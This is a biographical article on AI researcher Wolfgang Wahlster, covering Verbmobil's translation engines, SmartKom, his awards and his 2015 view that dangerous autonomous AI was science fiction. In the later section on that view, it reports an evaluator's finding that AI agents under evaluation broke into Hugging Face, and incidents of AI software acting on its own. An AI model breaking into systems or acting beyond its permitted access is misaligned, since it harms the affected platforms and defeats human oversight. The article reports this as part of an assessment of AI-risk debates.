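P(e) is the probability that an English speaker would produce the word sequence e. P(f | e) is the probability that f is the German counterpart of e. The group estimated both from 58,332 pairs of sentences, about half a million words in each language, that other project partners had recorded, transcribed and translated. The engine learned which words correspond and stored matching phrases of up to seven words. The phrases helped with verbs like "gehen", which usually means "go". The engine correctly rendered "Mir geht es gut"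 as "I am fine", but turned "Das Treffen geht bis 5 Uhr" ("The meeting lasts until five") into "The meeting is to five".

Many linguists had long considered this approach hopeless. Ney and colleagues quote Noam Chomsky, who in 1969 called the probability of a sentence an "entirely useless" notion. But the approach suited bad input. A misheard word can stop a rule-based system's whole analysis because no rule applies, whereas a probabilistic system always produces some translation.

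The scoring favoured this quality, because the judges counted a missing translation as wrong. Semantic transfer sometimes produced nothing when its analysis failed, though Becker credits it with the best translations when it succeeded. Its 62% error rate therefore includes some missing translations as well as bad ones. But a missing translation is little use to someone in a negotiation, and the gap is probably too large for the scoring rule to explain all of it. The dialogue-act engine, which the project had designed for robustness, did almost as badly.

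Wahlster (2001) drew a different lesson in *Robust Translation of Spontaneous Speech*, concluding that only the "combined muscle of deep and shallow processing" could solve the problem. The overall result was higher than the Aachen engine's 71% correct. But the comparison by Ney and colleagues leaves out the Siemens engine, which also learned from examples and, according to a chapter in Wahlster's book, reached 79% on the output of the speech recognisers. If the tests were comparable, combining all the engines improved very little on the best single one.

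A better argument for the symbolic side was that Verbmobil could print a summary, in German or English, of what the speakers had agreed in a conversation. This required an abstract record of the content, which only semantic transfer and the dialogue-act engine supplied. In his lecture slides, Wahlster listed a lack of robustness and dependence on a narrow subject as problems of hand-written knowledge, and expensive, scarce data as a problem of machine learning.

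Later translation systems learned from data. Statistical translation of phrases became the standard method in the 2000s, and neural networks replaced it in the 2010s. *Joint speech and text machine translation for up to 100 languages*, by Meta's SEAMLESS Communication Team (2025), presents a single neural model that translates speech from 101 languages into speech in 36. It outperformed systems that use separate programs for recognition and translation. *High-Fidelity Simultaneous Speech-To-Speech Translation*, by Labiausse and colleagues (2025), presents a model that speaks English while a French speaker is still talking, much as the Siemens engine had tried to do. Neither model contains a hand-written grammar. Verbmobil attempted the same task earlier, and two of its engines also relied on examples, but the project invested most in hand-written grammars, which translation systems have since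 abandoned.

### The German Future Prize

In 2001 Wahlster received the German Future Prize, the Federal President's award for technology and innovation, for the project "Language-understanding computers as dialogue and translation assistants". President Johannes Rau presented the prize, worth 500,000 marks (about 256,000 euros), in Berlin. According to DFKI, Wahlster was the first computer scientist to win it. He said in his speech that he was glad to receive it in the middle of his research career rather than at the end.

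The prize has existed since 1997 and rewards excellent research that leads to marketable products and creates jobs. Verbmobil met the commercial condition only indirectly, because the translator remained a prototype. DW mentions voice-controlled computer software as a possible use and a Japanese company that wanted the technology for a toy dog that fetches on command.

### SmartKom and SmartWeb

By then Wahlster was already directing SmartKom, which ran from 1999 to 2003 and returned to WIP's combination of words and pictures. WIP had only produced these as output, but SmartKom also let the user answer with speech, gestures and facial expressions, so both its input and its output were multimodal. Its partners included Siemens, Sony, Philips and DaimlerChrysler.

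The user interacted with an animated character called Smartakus. In a dialogue from Wahlster's lecture, a user looks through the evening's television programmes, finds nothing to watch and decides to go to the cinema. Smartakus shows a map of Heidelberg's cinemas and then a seating plan. The user points and asks for "two seats here", and Smartakus confirms the reservation.

The word "here" cannot be understood without the accompanying gesture. At SmartKom's public information kiosk, a camera followed the user's bare hand over a projected display. The system kept a description of everything it showed, so it could turn the hand's position into a list of objects the user might mean. It compared this list with the possible interpretations of the words and with the earlier conversation, so speech and gesture could each help clarify the other.

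Facial expression was the most experimental input, and the system distinguished only two states, neutral and annoyed. In Wahlster's example, Smartakus shows the evening's programme on one channel and the user says "Echt toll" ("Really great"). If the user looks neutral, Smartakus asks which programmes they want to watch or record. If the user looks annoyed, the system treats the remark as sarcasm and offers another channel.

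SmartKom offered 44 functions, from sending a fax to finding a car park, and could adapt its answers to the situation. When the user was watching television and not looking at the control screen, it gave a short spoken answer instead of a list. But each function required its own model of the task, so the system could not handle subjects its developers had not prepared.

SmartWeb, which ran from 2004 to 2007, tried to remove this limit by taking answers from the web. Wahlster was again the scientific director. Users spoke their questions into a mobile device, and the main demonstration was about the 2006 football World Cup. *SmartWeb Handheld* (Sonntag et al., 2007) describes a user who asks when Germany was world champion and then says "And Brazil?". HAM-RPM had filled in the missing words in this kind of question almost thirty years earlier. SmartWeb combined a structured store of football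 facts with online services and searches of ordinary web pages.

### What reached products

In his 2002/03 lecture, Wahlster credited Verbmobil with 20 products and eight spin-off companies. He directed the project himself, and he did not name the products or companies in his slides. Bub and colleagues give more specific examples from the first phase. Daimler-Benz and an IBM subsidiary used Verbmobil's software for connecting modules in their own speech and language systems, which was useful but far short of a portable translator for travellers.

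The Aachen group's work had a clearer path to public use. At a 1999 workshop at Johns Hopkins University, its members and their colleagues developed free software for learning which words correspond in two languages. Researchers used the resulting program, GIZA++, for more than a decade. Franz Josef Och, who helped write it, joined Google in 2004 and led the development of Google Translate.

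## Public views, later roles and honours

In a 2015 interview, German journalists asked Wahlster, then head of DFKI, about warnings from well-known entrepreneurs and scientists that AI could endanger humanity. He called the idea that AI could become independent and threaten humanity science fiction, and said that more than 30 years in the field had steadily increased his respect for human intelligence.

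### The argument of 2015

In Wahlster's view, machines learn in a fundamentally different way from people. Programs were already better than people at finding patterns in very large datasets, but they could acquire common sense only to a very limited extent, because it also draws on social and emotional intelligence. He said that in everyday matters AI had not even reached preschool level. No system of the time could have taught a child to ride a bicycle, and he saw no need for one to do so.

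He also pointed to the purpose of the research, which was to help people where help made sense, not to build a perfect copy of them. In the factories of Industrie 4.0, light robots would work next to people without a safety cage, pass them the right part at the right moment and take over tiring overhead work. The worker would still set the pace. Phones already used AI to find routes and answer spoken questions. This took extremely complex software, but he saw no sign of a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds people in nearly all mental tasks, developing in it.

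Wahlster partly blamed the futurist Ray Kurzweil for the public's fears. He complained that popular writers with no scientific standing in the field had raised false hopes for neural networks and then for expert systems, and he saw the same kind of bubble forming around machine learning. He said Germany had avoided the American "AI winters", when funding collapsed after such disappointments, by staying realistic.

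The point about common sense fairly described the machines of 2015, but it could show at most that superintelligence was not close. The difference between human and machine learning is a weaker argument, because a different way of learning can lead to a better result. Wahlster himself mentioned backgammon programs that were stronger than the best players. The purpose of the research doesn't address the fear of losing control, because people who have that fear worry about systems that do what their builders never intended.

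Wahlster took other dangers seriously. AI that controls critical equipment has to be reliable and secure, and he considered cyberattacks on it especially dangerous because people may not notice immediately that such complex software is behaving oddly. Large programs almost always contain errors, although automated proofs can rule them out in small safety-critical modules. Criminals or terrorists could also misuse AI.

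### Asking the machine why

Much of Wahlster's answer to these dangers was the explanation component, the subject of his 1981 thesis. He gave the example of a nuclear power station where a system that has learned from data recommends an emergency shutdown. In his view, the operator must be able to ask why and get an understandable answer, and should not carry out the recommendation if they cannot understand the explanation at all.

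He applied the same requirement to Watson, IBM's question-answering system. If Watson advised a doctor to perform a dangerous operation, he argued, the advice would have to come with reasons like those a colleague would give, and knowing that the system had evaluated ten million data points would not help. The doctor would need the reasons because he or she would be liable if the treatment harmed the patient, just as doctors had always been liable even when a textbook misprinted a dose.

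Wahlster's rule is safe only where doing nothing is safe, so the medical example is better than the reactor one. A doctor who declines an unexplained operation can usually order more tests or ask someone else. An operator who declines an unexplained shutdown leaves the reactor running, possibly in an emergency, whereas an unnecessary shutdown mostly costs money. This is why reactors have protection systems that shut them down automatically.

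He had also lowered his standard for explanations since HAM-RPM, which explained its answers using the same steps that produced them. By 2015 he accepted that nobody could follow in detail how a program learns from terabytes of data, and he asked for explanations that make the result at least plausible, though a plausible explanation can still be wrong. He raised the standard again in a statement in DFKI's *Prof. Wahlster Honored for Lifetime Achievement* (2023), saying that computers must be able to explain decisions "reliably and comprehensibly" in dialogue, but he did not say how a language model could do this.

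### Which uses to ban, 2018 to 2020

Wahlster was a member of the Data Ethics Commission, a group of 16 experts appointed by the German government in 2018 to advise it on data, algorithms and AI, until the commission finished its work in 2019. Its final opinion, published in October 2019, recommended sorting algorithmic systems into five levels according to the harm they could do. Systems on the lowest level would need no special rules. Operators would have to disclose more and accept checks at the second level, obtain approval before use at the third, and submit to continuous supervision at the fourth. The commission recommended a complete or partial ban on systems at the top level.

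The opinion was written jointly, but Wahlster described a similar "risk pyramid" as his own position a year later, in an interview in Plattform Lernende Systeme's *Künstliche Intelligenz zum Nutzen der Gesellschaft gestalten* (2020). He put chatbots that recommend recipes at the bottom and wanted them left alone, arguing that certifying every one would make no sense and would hold up innovation. He put direct communication between brains at the top, along with non-medical brain stimulation that makes people act against their will. He also called autonomous weapons that select their own victims unethical. He appealed to human dignity and self-determination as his standards.

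Wahlster supported certificates for risky products in between, partly for commercial reasons. He argued that a certificate protects a manufacturer against liability claims, and that whoever sets the standards for a technology later dominates its market. He said Germany was the first country to draw up a roadmap of standards for AI.

Wahlster's pyramid is easy to apply to a program with one purpose, but a general language model has no fixed level in it, because the same model can suggest a recipe or help write an attack on a computer network. He also required training data to be free of errors and prejudice and to come from trustworthy sources, a condition that models trained on large parts of the web cannot meet.

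Wahlster advised Germany to concentrate its industrial policy on what it already did well. He thought it was no longer worth investing heavily in online shopping platforms, because Amazon and Alibaba were too far ahead. He preferred factory automation, business software and robots that work alongside people. He estimated, without giving evidence, that Germany led the United States and China in industrial AI by two to three years. He also suggested that public authorities award contracts to the most innovative bid instead of the cheapest, as he said American and Chinese authorities already did.

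### Language models and agents

Wahlster's fullest statement on language models is his contribution to Plattform Lernende Systeme's *AI in Europe*, which is undated but, judging by the systems he mentions, was written in late 2025. He described the past fifty years of AI as a pendulum swinging between symbolic methods and numerical ones such as neural networks. Each time, a few "AI prophets" encouraged exaggerated hopes, industry and governments were disappointed, and the pendulum swung back. He believed the field was now moving towards hybrids of the two, much the same conclusion he had drawn from Verbmobil in 2001.

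Wahlster still considered large language models the best choice for search engines that answer questions on any subject, but for industry he recommended small models trained for a single field. These are faster and cheaper, use far less energy and, he argued, produce fewer made-up answers because they are less likely to mix up similar topics from different fields. He wanted developers to train them on tables, series of measurements and process models as well as text, since companies hold much of their knowledge in those forms.

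Wahlster's main evidence that smaller can be better was the Tiny Recursive Model, which has only seven million parameters (the numbers a network adjusts as it learns). The model improves its answer by revising it repeatedly, and he noted that it outperforms many large models on tests of general intelligence. But those tests consist of visual puzzles, and its developers trained it on puzzles of the same kind. The result supports his case for specialised industrial systems, but the model cannot hold a conversation, and its success provides little evidence about whether small models could replace large ones in general use.

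The hybrid approach still has supporters at his old institute. DFKI's 2026 article *Die Herausforderung der KI liegt jenseits der Singularität* argues that AI will need knowledge graphs, explicit representations of social norms, and rules that secure human control.

In 2015 Wahlster spoke of AI assistants and warned against permanently leaving all decisions to learning systems. Ten years later he welcomed "agentic" AI, which turns a task into a plan, hands parts of it to other programs and carries it out autonomously, if necessary over a long period. He still wanted results that people could understand and trust, but he did not discuss how a person would supervise or stop a group of such agents.

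### The 2015 view in 2026

Wahlster does not discuss superintelligence in any of these later statements. The "AI prophets" of 2025 were people who promised too much, not people who warned of danger. His "science fiction" verdict dates from 2015, several years before ChatGPT, so it would be unfair to quote it as his opinion of today's systems.

The preschool comparison is out of date for anything people do with words. A language model can now explain a joke, suggest why a friend might be offended, and tell a parent how to teach a child to cycle. Physical skills have lagged behind. At a December 2023 briefing recorded in Science Media Center's *AGI und Alignment* (2023), the Darmstadt AI professor Kristian Kersting remarked that ChatGPT, then one year old, still could not blow out a birthday candle. Running beside a child's wobbling bicycle also takes physical skill, and few machines can match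 a parent at it.

The bubble that Wahlster saw around machine learning did not burst either. When he received the Konrad Zuse Medal in 2025, he spoke of the "greatest heyday of AI to date", according to Saarland University, which machine learning had brought about. He also recalled some setbacks and years of scepticism among computer scientists, which makes the history of AI in Germany sound less sheltered than it had in 2015.

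His claim that AI could not become independent has held up worst. The evaluator METR reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents under evaluation had broken into Hugging Face in July. Hugging Face is a platform for sharing AI models. Deutschlandfunk's *Forscher warnen vor Super-KI* (2026) reports that even Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI were calling for a pause in development after several incidents in which AI software acted on its own.

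Some German-speaking researchers had disagreed with Wahlster from the start. Months after his interview, Mannino, Althaus and colleagues, including the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, argued in *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2015) that risks on this scale deserve to be taken very seriously even if they are unlikely. This objection does not depend on any forecast. To answer it, Wahlster would have had to show that the probability was practically zero, which he could not do by pointing to the shortcomings of the machines of 2015.

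Holger Hoos, an AI professor in Germany, signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4. In the Humboldt Foundation's *Europe must invest in AI*, he said researchers should use the break to understand the weaknesses of current systems and work out what rules they needed. Daniel Sonntag, who worked on SmartWeb and is now a scientific director at DFKI, is closer to Wahlster. In his interview with Müller, *We're Deploying Systems Faster Than We Can Build Safeguards*, he defends "weak" AI, meaning systems for limited tasks, but warns that developers are releasing highly capable systems before society has established safeguards and proper oversight.

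Wahlster could reply that he had denied two claims together, that AI would become independent and that it would threaten humanity. Breaking into a website falls far short of threatening humanity. Fersen (2026), who is himself worried about superintelligence, cites the International AI Safety Report 2026 in *Der Denkfehler der schützenden Gegenmacht* as finding that today's systems do not yet have the abilities needed for a comprehensive loss of control. Wahlster could add that the break-in is an example of a danger he had named himself, complex software that misbehaves before anyone notices.

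This is a good defence of his list of risks but a weaker one of the phrase "science fiction". The safety report appeared in February 2026, before the break-in, and it also describes progress in the abilities that a loss of control would require. In 2015 Wahlster treated unreliable software and runaway AI as separate subjects, but unreliable software can become a small-scale case of runaway AI once agents can plan and act for themselves.

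### Advisory posts since 2019

Since handing over the leadership of DFKI in 2019, Wahlster has been its Chief Executive Advisor. According to DFKI's *Professor Wolfgang Wahlster Honored with the Rudolf Diesel Medal 2025* (2025), he advises the management on strategy, sits on several supervisory boards and mentors young technology companies. The Hessian Center for Artificial Intelligence's page *Wolfgang Wahlster* counts ten seats on companies' supervisory and technical advisory boards. His company posts give him an interest in the AI regulation on which he advises the state, but he also knows from them how firms use the technology.

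The same page lists him as head of the steering group for the government's roadmap of AI standards and as president of AI Grid, a network that offers more than 300 young AI researchers mentoring and international contacts for their doctoral work. The Hessian centre also made him a fellow, a largely honorary position it gives to researchers with an international reputation to encourage exchange between scientists.

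Wahlster has been on the steering committee of the Learning Systems platform (Plattform Lernende Systeme) since 2017, when the research ministry set up the platform. About 200 members from science, business and society write reports on the opportunities and risks of AI in its working groups. The ministry appointed the steering committee, and in 2020 the minister was one of its two chairs, though the platform calls itself an independent broker. Managers from Bosch, SAP and Infineon sat on the committee with Wahlster. In a November 2020 position paper, the committee called for trustworthy AI that can be certified, better infrastructure for sharing data and more AI skills (Plattform Lernende Systeme, 2020). Wahlster also called for certifiable, trustworthy AI himself.

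He still speaks publicly for the platform. On 9 October 2026, Informationsdienst Wissenschaft (2026) announced a video in which he surveys the beginnings, strengths and future of AI research in Germany.

### Offices, academies and awards

The table leaves out the German Future Prize of 2001. Its dates come mainly from the curriculum vitae published by DFKI.

| Year | Office or honour | What the body is |
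|---|---|---|
| 1991–1993 | Chair of the trustees, IJCAII | Runs the International Joint Conferences on Artificial Intelligence |
| 1996–2000 | Chair, ECCAI (now EurAI) | Federation of Europe's national AI societies |
| 2000 | President, ACL | International association for computational linguistics |
| 2002 | Member, Mainz academy | Academy of Sciences and Literature |
| 2003 | Foreign member, Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences | Awards the Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry |
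| 2004 | Member, Leopoldina | Germany's national academy of sciences, founded in 1652 |
| 2004 | Member, acatech | Germany's academy of engineering |
| 2008 | Member, Berlin-Brandenburg academy | Academy of sciences and humanities in Berlin |
| 2013 | Donald E. Walker Award | IJCAI's award for service to the field |
| 2017–2018 | President, GDNÄ | Society of German scientists and physicians, founded in 1822 |
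| 2023 | Hall of Fame of German Research | Started by the business monthly *manager magazin* in 2009 |
| 2025 | Rudolf Diesel Medal | Innovation prize of the German Institute for Inventions |
| 2025 | Konrad Zuse Medal | Highest award of the German Informatics Society |

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences in Stockholm elected Wahlster as its first foreign member from German computer science. Several biographies call it the "Nobel Prize Academy", though no institution has that name. Foreign members may nominate candidates for the Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry. Membership is a considerable distinction, but Wahlster has not won a Nobel Prize.

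The awards recognise different things. Other researchers elected Wahlster to the academies, and the Walker award recognised his work for the international AI community. Business had more influence on two recent honours. Executives from companies such as Siemens, Daimler and Trumpf make the final choice for the Hall of Fame. The board that proposes candidates includes the president of Fraunhofer, which is a DFKI shareholder, and the president of acatech, of which Wahlster is a member. About sixty technology directors of medium-sized companies choose the winners of the Diesel Medal, which he received for promoting innovation. Computer scientists awarded him the Zuse Medal. He accepted it in Potsdam on 17 September 2025, according to GDNÄ's *Konrad Zuse Medal for Wolfgang Wahlster* (2025).

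Wahlster also holds the Federal Cross of Merit, First Class, and the higher Grand Cross of Merit. His DFKI profile lists honorary doctorates from Linköping, Darmstadt and Maastricht, and the Hessian centre also lists one from Prague. He is an honorary citizen of Saarbrücken, an honour DFKI dates to 2018 in his curriculum vitae and to 2019 in its Hall of Fame announcement.
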